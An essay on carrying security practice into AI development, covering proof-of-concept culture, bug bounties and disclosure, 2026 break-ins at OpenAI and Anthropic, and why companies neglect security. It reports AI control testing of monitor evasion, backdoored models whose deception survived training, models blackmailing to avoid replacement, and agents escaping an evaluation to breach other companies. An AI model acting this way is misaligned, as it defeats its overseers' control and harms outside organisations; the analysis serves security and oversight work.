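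In 2023 a user called lc proposed that alignment researchers adopt a slogan from hacker culture, "POC || GTFO". POC stands for "proof of concept", a working demonstration of an attack, and GTFO is a rude way of telling people who don't have one to leave. Predicting that something will go wrong carries little risk, since people remember the disasters that somebody foresaw and forget the predicted ones that never happened. A demonstration takes more effort, and other people can check it.

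Researchers need a threat model to define what counts as a failure before they can demonstrate one. Suppose a team claims that its monitoring program catches 95 per cent of attempts by an AI coding assistant to sabotage a project. A security specialist would ask what happens after the monitor catches one. If the developers switch the assistant off the first time it is caught, it has a 5 per cent chance of any success, because its first attempt has to get past the monitor. If they reject the change but let the assistant carry on, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The specialist would also ask whether the assistant knows how the monitor works, because the catch rate may fall if the assistant adapts its attempts to avoid detection. Researchers in a branch of alignment called AI control already test safeguards in roughly this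 way, with one team designing the monitoring and another playing a model that tries to get past it.

Demonstrations are harder to provide in alignment than in security, because many of the failures that worry alignment researchers involve systems that don't exist yet. A strict rule of ignoring any warning without a demonstration would dismiss these warnings whether they were right or wrong. Researchers can partly solve this by deliberately building a small version of the problem. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) mentions experiments in which researchers trained language models to behave in covertly malicious ways, then tried to remove the behaviour with further training. Some of the deception survived, which shows that such training can fail to remove a hidden flaw. The experiments don't show that the flaw would arise if nobody planted it, so a sceptic could accept the results and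 still think the danger remote.

A mathematical argument can sometimes replace a working attack. Hutter had defined AIXI exactly, so other researchers could agree with Hay about what it would do. If Hutter had described it only in words, he could have said he meant something else. This is part of why Arbital recommends formal proposals, although much of what people now want to know about large language models does not fit a formal definition.

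Security specialists also expect people other than the designer to do the attacking. The Arbital page cites Schneier's observation that anyone can invent a system that they cannot break themselves. He therefore asks people who vouch for a system's security to "show me what you've broken". The page similarly recommends asking anyone who claims expertise in AI safety which flaws they have found in other people's proposals, and whether they could prove that the flaws were real.

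MIRI gave new researchers an exercise in which they had to write a simple program that would do something useful and non-trivial on a computer with unlimited power or, failing that, one that would destroy the world. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would really do. The exercise gives newcomers quick feedback, which alignment research usually lacks. But the program never runs, so the senior colleagues' judgement is the only check on who was right, and newcomers could pick up their mistakes along with their skill.

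A record of breaking things shows that a researcher can find flaws, which alignment research needs, but judging people by it alone may undervalue those who are good at designing something worth attacking. Arbital partly addresses this by telling researchers to ask what is still useful in a proposal once they have found out what it does.

The remaining practice, disclosure, concerns what happens after somebody finds a flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement, a researcher reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the two agree on when to publish. OpenAI asks people who report flaws in its products to keep the details to themselves while it works on a fix, and agrees to treat their reports as confidential in return. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets out a policy for flaws the company finds in other organisations' software.

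This arrangement works less well for flaws in AI models, because a prompt that gets round one model's rules may also work on models from several other companies, and telling only one developer leaves the rest exposed. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer it may affect. They wanted these programmes to cover general-purpose AI systems broadly, since many harmful flaws are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

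Companies have moved some way towards this. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, text from an attacker that takes over an AI agent, and answers that reveal OpenAI's confidential information. Jailbreaks are outside its scope, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns for particular harms, such as dangerous biological information. A researcher with a new jailbreak may therefore have to wait for an invitation or a suitable campaign to be paid for it.

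### What security specialists have to learn

Security specialists who move into AI soon find that demonstrating an attack once proves less than they are used to. An attack on ordinary software usually works again on an identical machine, but a language model may give different answers to the same question, so an attack that succeeds once may fail later. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty therefore requires attacks on agents to work at least half of the time.

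Ten attempts are too few to check even this simple rule reliably. An attack that works 30 per cent of the time will succeed at least five times in about 15 per cent of ten-attempt tests, and one that works half of the time will succeed fewer than five times in about 38 per cent of them. The threshold is also a poor measure of danger, because an attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet somebody could try it on many people. The rule is still a reasonable way to decide which reports engineers should read first.

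Models also make things up, which can mislead testers. In May 2025 an outsider told OpenAI that one of its models seemed to be revealing another customer's data. The outsider received only an automatic acknowledgement and, after more than six weeks, published a warning. It turned out that the model had received an empty input and invented the text. The outsider accepted this explanation and apologised. Someone used to databases would naturally assume that private-looking text was real data, and a quick reply from a person who understood the model could have cleared this up in a day.

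Specialists in personnel security, who try to stop employees from harming their employers, have to start considering AI systems as well as people. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Organisations increasingly give AI systems access to documents, code and email, as they would a new employee. When they wrote, Martin and Mercer thought that few personnel security practitioners were thinking about AI insiders and few AI experts about insider risk.

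They propose describing human and AI insiders with the same list of characteristics. One of the six main characteristics is competence, which determines how much harm an insider can do. The other five are below.

| Characteristic | In an employee | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Knows that an action is illicit and does it anyway | May follow from its design, its instructions or unforeseen behaviour in pursuit of a goal |
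| Outside influence | A foreign state or criminal group recruits, directs or coerces the person | An outsider manipulates the system, for example with hidden instructions or poisoned data |
| Concealment | Hides the activity to avoid capture | May be too fast and too strange for people to follow |
| Timing | Usually turns after joining | May have the flaw on arrival, or acquire it from new data, edited instructions or tampering |
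| Access | Often accumulates permissions when changing jobs | Often has wide access from the start, because that makes it useful |

The access row probably gives security staff the most immediate work. They already know that permissions pile up, and they can review an AI system's permissions as they would a person's. But they will have to do it sooner, because the system may start with the kind of access that an employee accumulates over ten years.

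Some security methods used with people don't carry over well to AI systems. Martin and Mercer use a model in which a trustworthy person has benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three apply reasonably well to AI systems, but intentions are less clear-cut. Punishment is also less useful, since a system has no career or liberty to lose. However, a company might be able to run a very large number of tests on a language model in a day, whereas judging a person's trustworthiness takes much longer.

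Security staff should be especially careful with controls that require two people to approve a request. If two copies of the same model approve it instead, they may make the same mistake for the same reason, so the second copy may add little protection, like the extra keys in Yudkowsky's password example. A person or a substantially different system is much more useful as a second reviewer.

Martin and Mercer may have been too quick to reject a parallel between AI models facing replacement and employees who turn against an employer shortly before they leave. They saw no obvious equivalent, reasoning that current language models are not self-aware and so are unlikely to become hostile merely because someone is about to switch them off. But a system can act against its own replacement without being self-aware if it has a goal that the replacement would obstruct. In experiments that Anthropic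 published later in 2025, models in simulated companies sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

Their larger proposal is still sensible, but they caution that many personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them. An AI company that copies a vetting procedure may be adopting one that never worked very well on people.

### Careers, mentors and shared tests

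The simplest way to move knowledge between the fields is for people to change jobs. In 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, encouraged people concerned about global catastrophic risks to consider careers in information security, partly because of its importance for AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has recommended the same path. Experienced security engineers can help an AI company protect its model weights almost immediately, since much of that work resembles security work at a bank. Containment requires more knowledge of how models behave, and alignment research requires considerably more than containment.

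Mentoring can shorten the process. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced ones, and the first AI Security Bootcamp gave each participant a mentor for the final project. Bug bounties can also help people outside any organisation learn. OpenAI (2023) announced its first bounty that April. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, which runs the programme, told The Record (*ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*) that the early response was "noisy", with many people who would not normally enter such a competition. Bugcrowd steered the less skilled ones towards its own training courses. This is a cheap way to find people who want to learn, but Ellis gave no figures for how many of them later found serious flaws.

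By March 2025, OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme had funded 28 research projects, on subjects including prompt injection, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise*. OpenAI said that it also shared "tradecraft" with other AI laboratories.

Shared testing brings specialists from different organisations closer together. A red team attacks a system at its owners' request to show them its weaknesses, and a joint red team can include both people who know the model and people who know how to break into computers. The team has to agree on a threat model before it starts, so its members have to explain their assumptions to one another. Government bodies are well suited to joining these tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's collaboration with the American and British institutes that study AI security.

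### How companies received outsiders in 2026

Outside researchers will keep reporting flaws only if companies treat them reasonably well, and on paper companies do. In a 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI promised people who followed the guidelines "safe harbour", which usually means not taking legal action against them. It also promised to send a first response promptly, fix flaws in good time and credit whoever reported a flaw first.

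In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a security company, used Anthropic's Claude to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. A Reuters article carried by NDTV reports that they also reached some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository. OpenAI says the repository holds only some of its code and no model weights. The researchers reached it less than 72 hours after their first discovery, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* reports that they proved their access without digging through private code, by submitting a proposed change to an internal repository and stopping there.

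OpenAI took only about 14 hours to fix its own part of the problem, but its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, was less welcoming. In a Slack channel that the two companies shared, he wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths to demonstrate OpenAI's weaknesses. "We just felt like they were angry at us," Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron told Frenkel and colleagues. Stuckey later apologised, and an OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, thanked the researchers. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500, which covered only the flaw in OpenAI's own systems because the other was in forum software made by a different organisation.

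Staff who want working demonstrations of attacks have to be ready to see one carried out on their own company. Hacktron's report was convincing because the researchers went as far as they did. If they had stopped at the forum and only predicted that an attacker could get from there to OpenAI's code, the company could easily have dismissed the bug as somebody else's. Still, a security chief may have good reason to dislike strangers entering employees' accounts, and bounty programmes need limits on how far a tester can go.

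In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies the security of Apple computers, found that malicious software already on a Mac could take control of the ChatGPT application and read the user's whole conversation history. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, called the flaw "insanely trivial" to exploit and needed about a dozen lines of code to prove it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

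Wardle told Frenkel and colleagues that his report made no progress in the official bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid him $500, which he considered low for its severity. An attacker needed to have malicious software on the computer already, which limits the danger and may partly explain the size of the payment. Pusateri said that OpenAI took security reports seriously and acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised, but recognised "a need to move faster".

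The two accounts conflict unless "immediately" means as soon as the right engineer hears about the flaw. The delay before that is more worrying than the $500. A reporter with friends at OpenAI could skip the queue, but a student who found the same flaw probably could not.

A third group, Parameter Labs, received $5,000 for a flaw that let an attacker take private data from signed-in ChatGPT users who opened a shared link. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the payment was "a bit cheap" for something so serious, and also noted in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (2026) that OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

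Anthropic had its own dispute in October with Cathedral Systems, a security start-up whose founders had worked for the US government's former Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral had tested Anthropic's security under the company's bounty programme. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer information, and Slack messages. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post article, adds that the messages included discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models.

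Anthropic replied that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not obtain source code, model weights or customers' conversations. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day and disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the repairs. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

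Outsiders can't easily judge the rule-breaking charge, because only the two companies know exactly what Cathedral did and reported. Both also have an interest in how the story sounds. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Cathedral sells security services, including to three federal agencies. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI company Cognition, is more independent. He examined the findings, called them serious and said they showed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software suppliers, although he considered this a problem across the industry.

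The speed of the break-in is weaker evidence about AI agents than the headlines suggest. Cathedral's human researchers had failed over several days, but by Anthropic's account they were attacking its own software, and the team turned to its suppliers' software afterwards. The agents may have succeeded quickly because they were much better than the people or because the suppliers' software was much easier to get into.

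### The higher bounties

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced a new internal security sprint, larger bounties and a partnership with Cathedral, in which researchers from both companies would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses together. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* quotes Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, as saying that OpenAI was "setting an important example". The partnership is effectively a joint red team. Partners usually see more than outsiders do, but they also have more reason to keep an embarrassing discovery quiet, so OpenAI will still need outsiders like Wardle.

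The new bounties mostly raise payments for ordinary serious findings. OpenAI had raised its top award from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, but Hacktron's $6,500 shows that the maximum is a poor guide to a typical payment. Based on the ranges in Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the midpoints for medium, high and critical flaws rise more than fourfold on average. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for critical flaws in main products such as ChatGPT, while the limit for exceptional ones stays at $100,000.

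OpenAI gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The award for it rises from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The higher figure assumes several bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The advertised maximum of $171,925 on a base of $100,000 implies a third multiplier of 1.15 for the most loyal researchers. Together, the three multipliers raise an award by about 72 per cent, from $30,000 to $51,577 in OpenAI's example. A newcomer with a high-quality report of the same flaw in an older feature would get at most $34,500, assuming that newcomers receive no loyalty bonus.

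The bonus for quality rewards a reliable proof of concept, because engineers can fix a flaw faster when they can reproduce it. It should also help with the plausible reports that AI tools can produce in great numbers, many of which describe flaws that are not real. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports. Clubic notes that OpenAI did not present its changes as a response to this problem. The bonus is also gentler than lc's slogan, since a researcher without a perfect demonstration can still send a report and earn the base award.

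OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still waiting for an award, and promised to pay the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. Hacktron and Objective-See had been paid in September or earlier, so neither qualified.

Larger payments would not have solved Wardle's first problem, which was getting somebody to read the report. OpenAI could show whether that has improved by publishing how long strangers who submit reports wait for a first reply from a person.

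## Why have AI companies been slow to take up security?

Wardle had to contact people he knew at OpenAI before his report made any progress. According to press reports from the autumn of 2026, some OpenAI employees also struggled to get the company to act on their warnings. AI companies have had money, skilled engineers and years of warnings, so lack of means is a poor explanation for their slowness. Other possible explanations are habits of open exchange that researchers brought from academia, rapid growth from a small research group, competition over release dates, and the fact that outsiders bear part of the losses from security failures. Each would leave different evidence, so we can check them against the record.

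### What OpenAI's employees warned about

In November 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board. Some employees had begun doing so before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could access sensitive information relatively easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Reuters does not name any of the sources for the main claims.

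| Claim about OpenAI | Sources | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Staff raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch and concluded that management put competition first | Five unnamed people | It invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states |
| Most code was in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many unrelated projects | Five unnamed people | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls |
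| Much research documentation was on GitHub, a site for storing code, and Slack, a messaging service | Five unnamed people | It has restricted access to sensitive work (one of the unnamed people agrees) |
| Internal tools, including closed environments for testing new models, had no regular security reviews | Three unnamed people | It now reviews its internal tools regularly |

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, added that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and regards protecting its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance. She said its recent actions showed that the security programme was working, "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI also said it has a strong approach to security under its security chief, Stuckey, who joined in October 2024.

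The claims and the replies conflict less than they seem to, because the unnamed people mostly describe how OpenAI used to work and the company mostly describes how it works now. Five insiders are unlikely to be wrong about something as simple as where the code was. Their account of what management cared about deserves less weight because it is an inference about other people's motives. The three people who described the testing tools may also be among the five, so there may be fewer than eight witnesses in total.

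When a company keeps its code in a single repository, one stolen login or one disloyal employee can expose work unrelated to that person's job. Reuters notes that OpenAI's code was so dense and complicated that it may once have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now sift through it. The AI industry's own products have thus removed whatever protection that complexity gave OpenAI.

Employees often modified the testing tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. These tools are meant to contain systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though Reuters does not claim that an unchecked change allowed those agents to escape.

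Frenkel and colleagues reported a more specific case in the New York Times on 29 September 2026. Two OpenAI employees had emailed warnings about security, and the company set the warnings aside to keep to its schedule. A written warning is better evidence than an impression of what managers cared about, since somebody can later compare it with what happened. But two emails can't show how often OpenAI acted on warnings, and warnings that a company heeds rarely make the news.

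An earlier intrusion had already shown the danger of sharing so much inside OpenAI. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and obtained details about its technology. Fortune (2024), relaying another New York Times report, says that OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or law enforcement, including the FBI. The hacker apparently had no link to a foreign government. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that the breach exposed divisions within the company over the risks of AI, and that an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board about the danger of foreign theft.

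OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This suggests that the breach was limited, but it also supports the employees' complaint. Reuters says the hacker took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If both accounts are right, those details were in channels that every employee could read.

### Other companies

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, reported similar habits across the industry in 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), the firm spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI companies, in coordination with the State Department. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, gave the example of staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. Gladstone also heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision.

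One security official reportedly said that his company wasn't worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its own had appeared in China. This is weak reasoning, since a thief has good reason to hide what he stole. Suppose the official thought there was a 30 per cent chance that China had stolen the company's work, and that a thief would reveal it one time in ten. Seeing no such model should lower his estimate only to about 28 per cent.

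The anecdote needs some caution because it passed from an insider to Edouard Harris, Gladstone's head of technology, and then to a newspaper. To protect its sources, Gladstone would not link any problem to a particular company, so outsiders can't check which companies worked this way. The State Department said that the firm's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The findings are useful as a record of what some insiders may have seen in 2024, but they can't show how the companies work now.

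The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, in April of that year. The group got in on the day the model's limited release began, using access Anthropic had given to a contractor. In March, a misconfigured publishing system had revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and Anthropic had mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

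The essay is a second-hand source for these events, and it uses them to argue for tighter security. People can also use a model without having copied its weights. Still, the incident resembles Cathedral's break-in six months later, since both went through other companies that Anthropic relied on. A supplier's poor security can expose an AI company even if the company's own employees are careful.

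Overall ratings of security are even less certain. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly RAND's SL3, a little above Thiergart's estimate. Both are personal judgements about a group of companies and can't replace an independent inspection of one company. According to the essay, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network, though not yet in the way SL4 requires, and lets only approved programs run on some systems. The second is an SL4 measure, but a company needs more than a few of these to reach SL4.

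RAND's original security levels also concern weights, so even an accurate SL3 rating would not show how well a company protects its Slack messages. The incidents at OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026 could have happened even if both companies protected their weights decently and much else poorly.

### Open habits and rapid growth

Machine learning has an academic background, and its researchers are used to discussing their methods freely, so they put their notes where colleagues can find them. Reuters adds that OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately tried to keep a more open research culture, partly because it attracts employees and may lead to breakthroughs. A company that closes its channels may therefore lose some of the people and ideas that made it successful.

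Companies can change what they share. Google DeepMind told members of Congress in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published its work because of concerns about China, according to The Washington Times. A source close to the meeting thought the company was more concerned about research security than academics were. Publishing less is probably easier than restricting what colleagues can read, because it affects outsiders first, whereas internal restrictions immediately affect everyone's work.

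Academic habits are a poor explanation for the testing tools. Someone who wants to share ideas freely has no particular reason to object when an engineer checks a test environment for security holes. The single repository is also weak evidence of academic influence, because ordinary software companies use single repositories too, to make code easier to reuse.

Rapid growth better explains the repository and the tools. Letting everyone read the code is convenient and fairly safe in a research group of a few dozen people who know one another, but it becomes more dangerous as the group grows. Suppose each person has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of deliberately leaking the code. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 1 per cent with 100 people and about 39 per cent with 5,000.

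The same thing happens to tools as a company grows. A researcher adapts a tool for a single experiment, other teams start to rely on it, and after a while nobody remembers that it was only meant to last a fortnight. Edouard Harris remarked that security was "far lower" at smaller AI companies than at giants such as Google and Microsoft. This is consistent with the effect of growth, since older companies have had longer to build security departments.

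But growth explains only how the weaknesses arose, not why OpenAI's leaders didn't deal with them sooner. If the five people are right, employees had been complaining since before ChatGPT, so the leaders had several years to change practices the company had outgrown.

The danger may also have grown faster than anyone's defences. In *The Defender's Window*, published in August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the Hugging Face incident gave an early look at what typical attackers would soon be able to do, and that AI models were making longstanding security gaps easier to find and exploit. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that the time between discovering a flaw and confirming that it is exploitable has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Taking a month to repair a flaw might have been prudent in 2022, but a company that still did so in 2026 might have been reckless.

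This partly excuses companies for being unprepared for AI attackers, but it doesn't excuse them for the risks their staff had described in 2022, when a spy would have needed only patience and an employee's password. AI companies were also better placed than anyone else to foresee how their products would help attackers.

### Release dates

The clearest evidence that competition is a cause comes from Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026. He wrote on X that with competition so intense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from "our greatest national adversaries". Reuters quotes him alongside unnamed sources who had a similar impression. His post is about the industry's leaders in general, so it supports the explanation but doesn't show that OpenAI rejected any particular measure to save time. The two emails in the New York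 Times come closer to showing that.

Jan Leike had made a broader criticism in May 2024, after leaving OpenAI, where he had led the team responsible for preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he said the company should spend "much more of our bandwidth" on preparing for its next models, and listed security and confidentiality alongside monitoring, alignment and several other subjects. OpenAI replied that it did not yet know when it would reach its safety bar for releases, and that it would accept later releases. If the New York Times account is right, the company did not always apply that principle when staff warned it about security.

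Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that he often heard people in the industry say they could not take time for safety and security because China would catch up. He called this an illusion because, he said, others were routinely stealing American work anyway. He gave no evidence of how often this happened, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on the exact rate. If a rival country can copy a new model soon after it is trained, finishing the model a month earlier also lets the rival copy it a month earlier.

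Companies compete for staff as well as customers. A researcher who dislikes working through a locked-down interface can move to a company that doesn't have one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore warns against designing the strongest possible defences without regard to the people who will work under them, and advises companies to consult staff widely on what they want from a more secure workplace.

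### Delay against a shared loss

A company may rationally choose too little security because it bears only part of the harm from a theft or accident. Suppose a security measure would delay a release, at a cost of D to the company alone, and would lower the probability of a serious theft or accident by q. Such an event would do total harm H, of which the company would bear a share s, and customers, other companies and the public would bear the rest. On average, the measure saves the company s × q × H, so the company gains only if that amount exceeds D. Assuming the delay costs outsiders nothing, everyone taken together gains if q × H exceeds D. When D lies between these two amounts, the measure is worthwhile overall, but the company loses by adopting it.

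For example, suppose delaying a release by a month costs a company $200 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion loss from 10 to 4 per cent. The delay prevents an average of $600 million in harm. If the company would bear a fifth of the loss, it saves only $120 million, so it does better to release on time. The delay is worthwhile for the company only if it would bear more than a third of the loss.

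Competition makes the problem worse, because much of the cost of delay may come from losing customers to a rival. Suppose these lost customers account for $150 million of the $200 million, and the rival is the same size and faces the same choice. The table shows the company's average gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither company delaying.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases on time |
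|---|---|---|
| Company delays | +70 | −80 |
| Company releases on time | +150 | 0 |

Two competing AI companies are better off if both delay their releases to work on security than if neither does. But each company is better off releasing on time whatever its rival does, so neither delays. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that binds both companies would solve it, unlike a promise by one of them.

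*Closing the AI Security Gap* said that AI companies had strong incentives to do little about security and that there was no sign government would compel them to do more. It called on the leading companies to commit jointly to stronger security for their riskiest internal models, which would help if they kept the commitment.

A company also bears less of the loss from a breach if the public doesn't find out, so a company that expects to keep breaches quiet has less reason to prevent them. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for about fifteen months and presumably lost no customers over it during that time.

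The Hugging Face incident fits the calculation in one respect, because other companies suffered part of the harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached a customer of Modal Labs, and that OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert on 27 June but decided not to stop the evaluation. Stopping it would have delayed OpenAI's work, and the other companies had no say in the decision. But the staff may have thought the danger was small.

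### Where the incentive falls short

Managers who don't see a danger need a different remedy from managers who don't care about it, because a company acts on the risk it believes in. If managers thought that the delay in the example would lower the risk by only one percentage point, they would value it at $100 million even if the company had to bear the entire loss, and they would still release on time. Making AI companies pay for the harm they cause would do little to change that decision. These managers need better information about the risk. The security official in Gladstone's story also seems not to have seen the danger.

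The calculation also fits poorly with how companies treated their own secrets. A company loses its advantage when a competitor steals its training method, so it bears a large share of the loss. If shared losses were the main cause, companies should have guarded their methods closely and neglected containment. But according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI kept research notes on Slack and most of its code in one repository. Open habits and rapid growth explain this better.

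The calculation could be defended in two ways. First, a foreign intelligence service might use a stolen method for military purposes without taking any customers from OpenAI, in which case the public would bear most of the loss. Second, secrets may lose their value quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI described some models with freely available weights as only a few months behind the leading ones in cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). A company that expects others to match its work within months has less reason to delay a release to protect that work. Both arguments are plausible, but neither explains why researchers would leave valuable notes where any colleague could read them when moving the notes would take almost no effort.

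Anthropic's mistakes in March 2026 are also hard to explain as a choice to put others at risk. The company published information about its own model prematurely and exposed its own source code, and it probably suffered most of the harm from both. A wrongly configured publishing system looks more like carelessness than a deliberate risk. Incentives still had some influence, because managers can decide how much to spend on preventing mistakes.

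Companies' spending on security is a better test, as long as money is considered separately from time. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* (2025) says the company had reviewed more than a thousand applications for its cybersecurity grants over two years. Grants to outsiders cost money but don't delay a model. So Widmann may be right that OpenAI invests heavily in security, and its former employees may also be right that it would not slow down for security. The calculation concerns delay, so large budgets are only weak evidence against it.

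In August 2026 OpenAI also gave up development time, moving engineers from building products to repairing flaws. An unnamed person told Reuters that it had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security. OpenAI announced the same share but called them "product" engineers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. Competition had not eased, so competition alone can't explain the change.

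The calculation can explain it if OpenAI's share of the expected loss had risen. The agents had broken into OpenAI's own research systems as well as another company's, and the White House and local, state and federal officials were asking questions. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters suggests that extra security could complicate such plans by slowing the company down, but a serious breach just before a sale could be far more expensive. The incident may equally have convinced managers that the risk was larger than they had thought.

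OpenAI's promise of $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models over six months, also reported in The Tribune, would largely protect other organisations. The offer probably costs OpenAI less than the stated value, because the product is its own, and it may win customers. A company that counted only its own losses could therefore have reason to make the same offer, so it does not show that OpenAI would accept a delay for the sake of outsiders.

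Publicity may have had some effect too. Reuters reported that OpenAI announced its next internal security sprint after the agency asked it to comment on the employees' warnings. OpenAI may already have been planning the sprint, but an unflattering article makes the company itself suffer more of the harm from weak security, even when nothing has been stolen.

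## Which working practices make secure behaviour routine?

Researchers still have deadlines even when their company's leaders will accept some delay for security. They are more likely to work securely if doing so takes little extra effort, and if somebody nearby can help when it takes more.

### Why people get round the rules

More training may not stop staff breaking security rules if the rules are too hard to follow. Security departments often respond with training because they blame ignorance or carelessness. Suppose a company makes everyone choose a new password every month. People can't remember them all, so they write them down or add a number to the old one. The security department finds the notes, decides that staff can't be trusted and introduces a stricter rule, which is even harder to follow. Staff also lose respect for other security rules, including the sensible ones.

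*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two companies to describe, in economic terms, how people decide whether to follow security rules. Employees weigh the benefits of following a rule against the drawbacks, and there is a limit, called the compliance budget, to the trouble they will take for their employer's security. Once they reach it they start ignoring rules, so the paper advises organisations to use the budget where compliance matters most.

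Every security rule uses up some of a researcher's limited patience for all of them. Suppose she will tolerate 15 minutes of security procedures a day. If the expenses system and the remote-access software take ten, she will probably skip a checkpoint procedure that takes another ten. Simplifying the expenses login might then protect the model better than a lecture about checkpoints. These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has a fixed limit, and people surely tolerate more for a rule that makes sense to them.

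In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) looked at what people do instead of following the rules. They analysed roughly 50-minute interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it, but many had found ways round the official rules.

| Obstacle | People who mentioned it | What some of them did |
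|---|---|---|
| A security measure blocked their work | 53 | Had senders rename files so that the email filter would accept them |
| The approved method was slow | 47 | Moved files on an unencrypted memory stick |
| IT support was slow | 38 | Used a colleague's account (13 people) |
| They had too many passwords | 37 | Wrote them down and hid or guarded the paper |
| Systems did not adapt when staff or duties changed | 28 | Let a colleague into their email while they were away |

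Kirlappos and colleagues call these workarounds shadow security. They differ from disobedience because the employee is still trying to protect something. The person with the memory stick, for example, deleted the file from it afterwards. The same is true of a researcher who copies a checkpoint to her own cloud account and plans to delete it two days later.

The participants had answered a notice in the company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The counts of workarounds are probably too low, because the interviewers did not encourage people to admit to them. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 interviews, also traces rule-breaking to conflict between security and productive work, but it probably uses many of the same interviews, so it adds little independent support.

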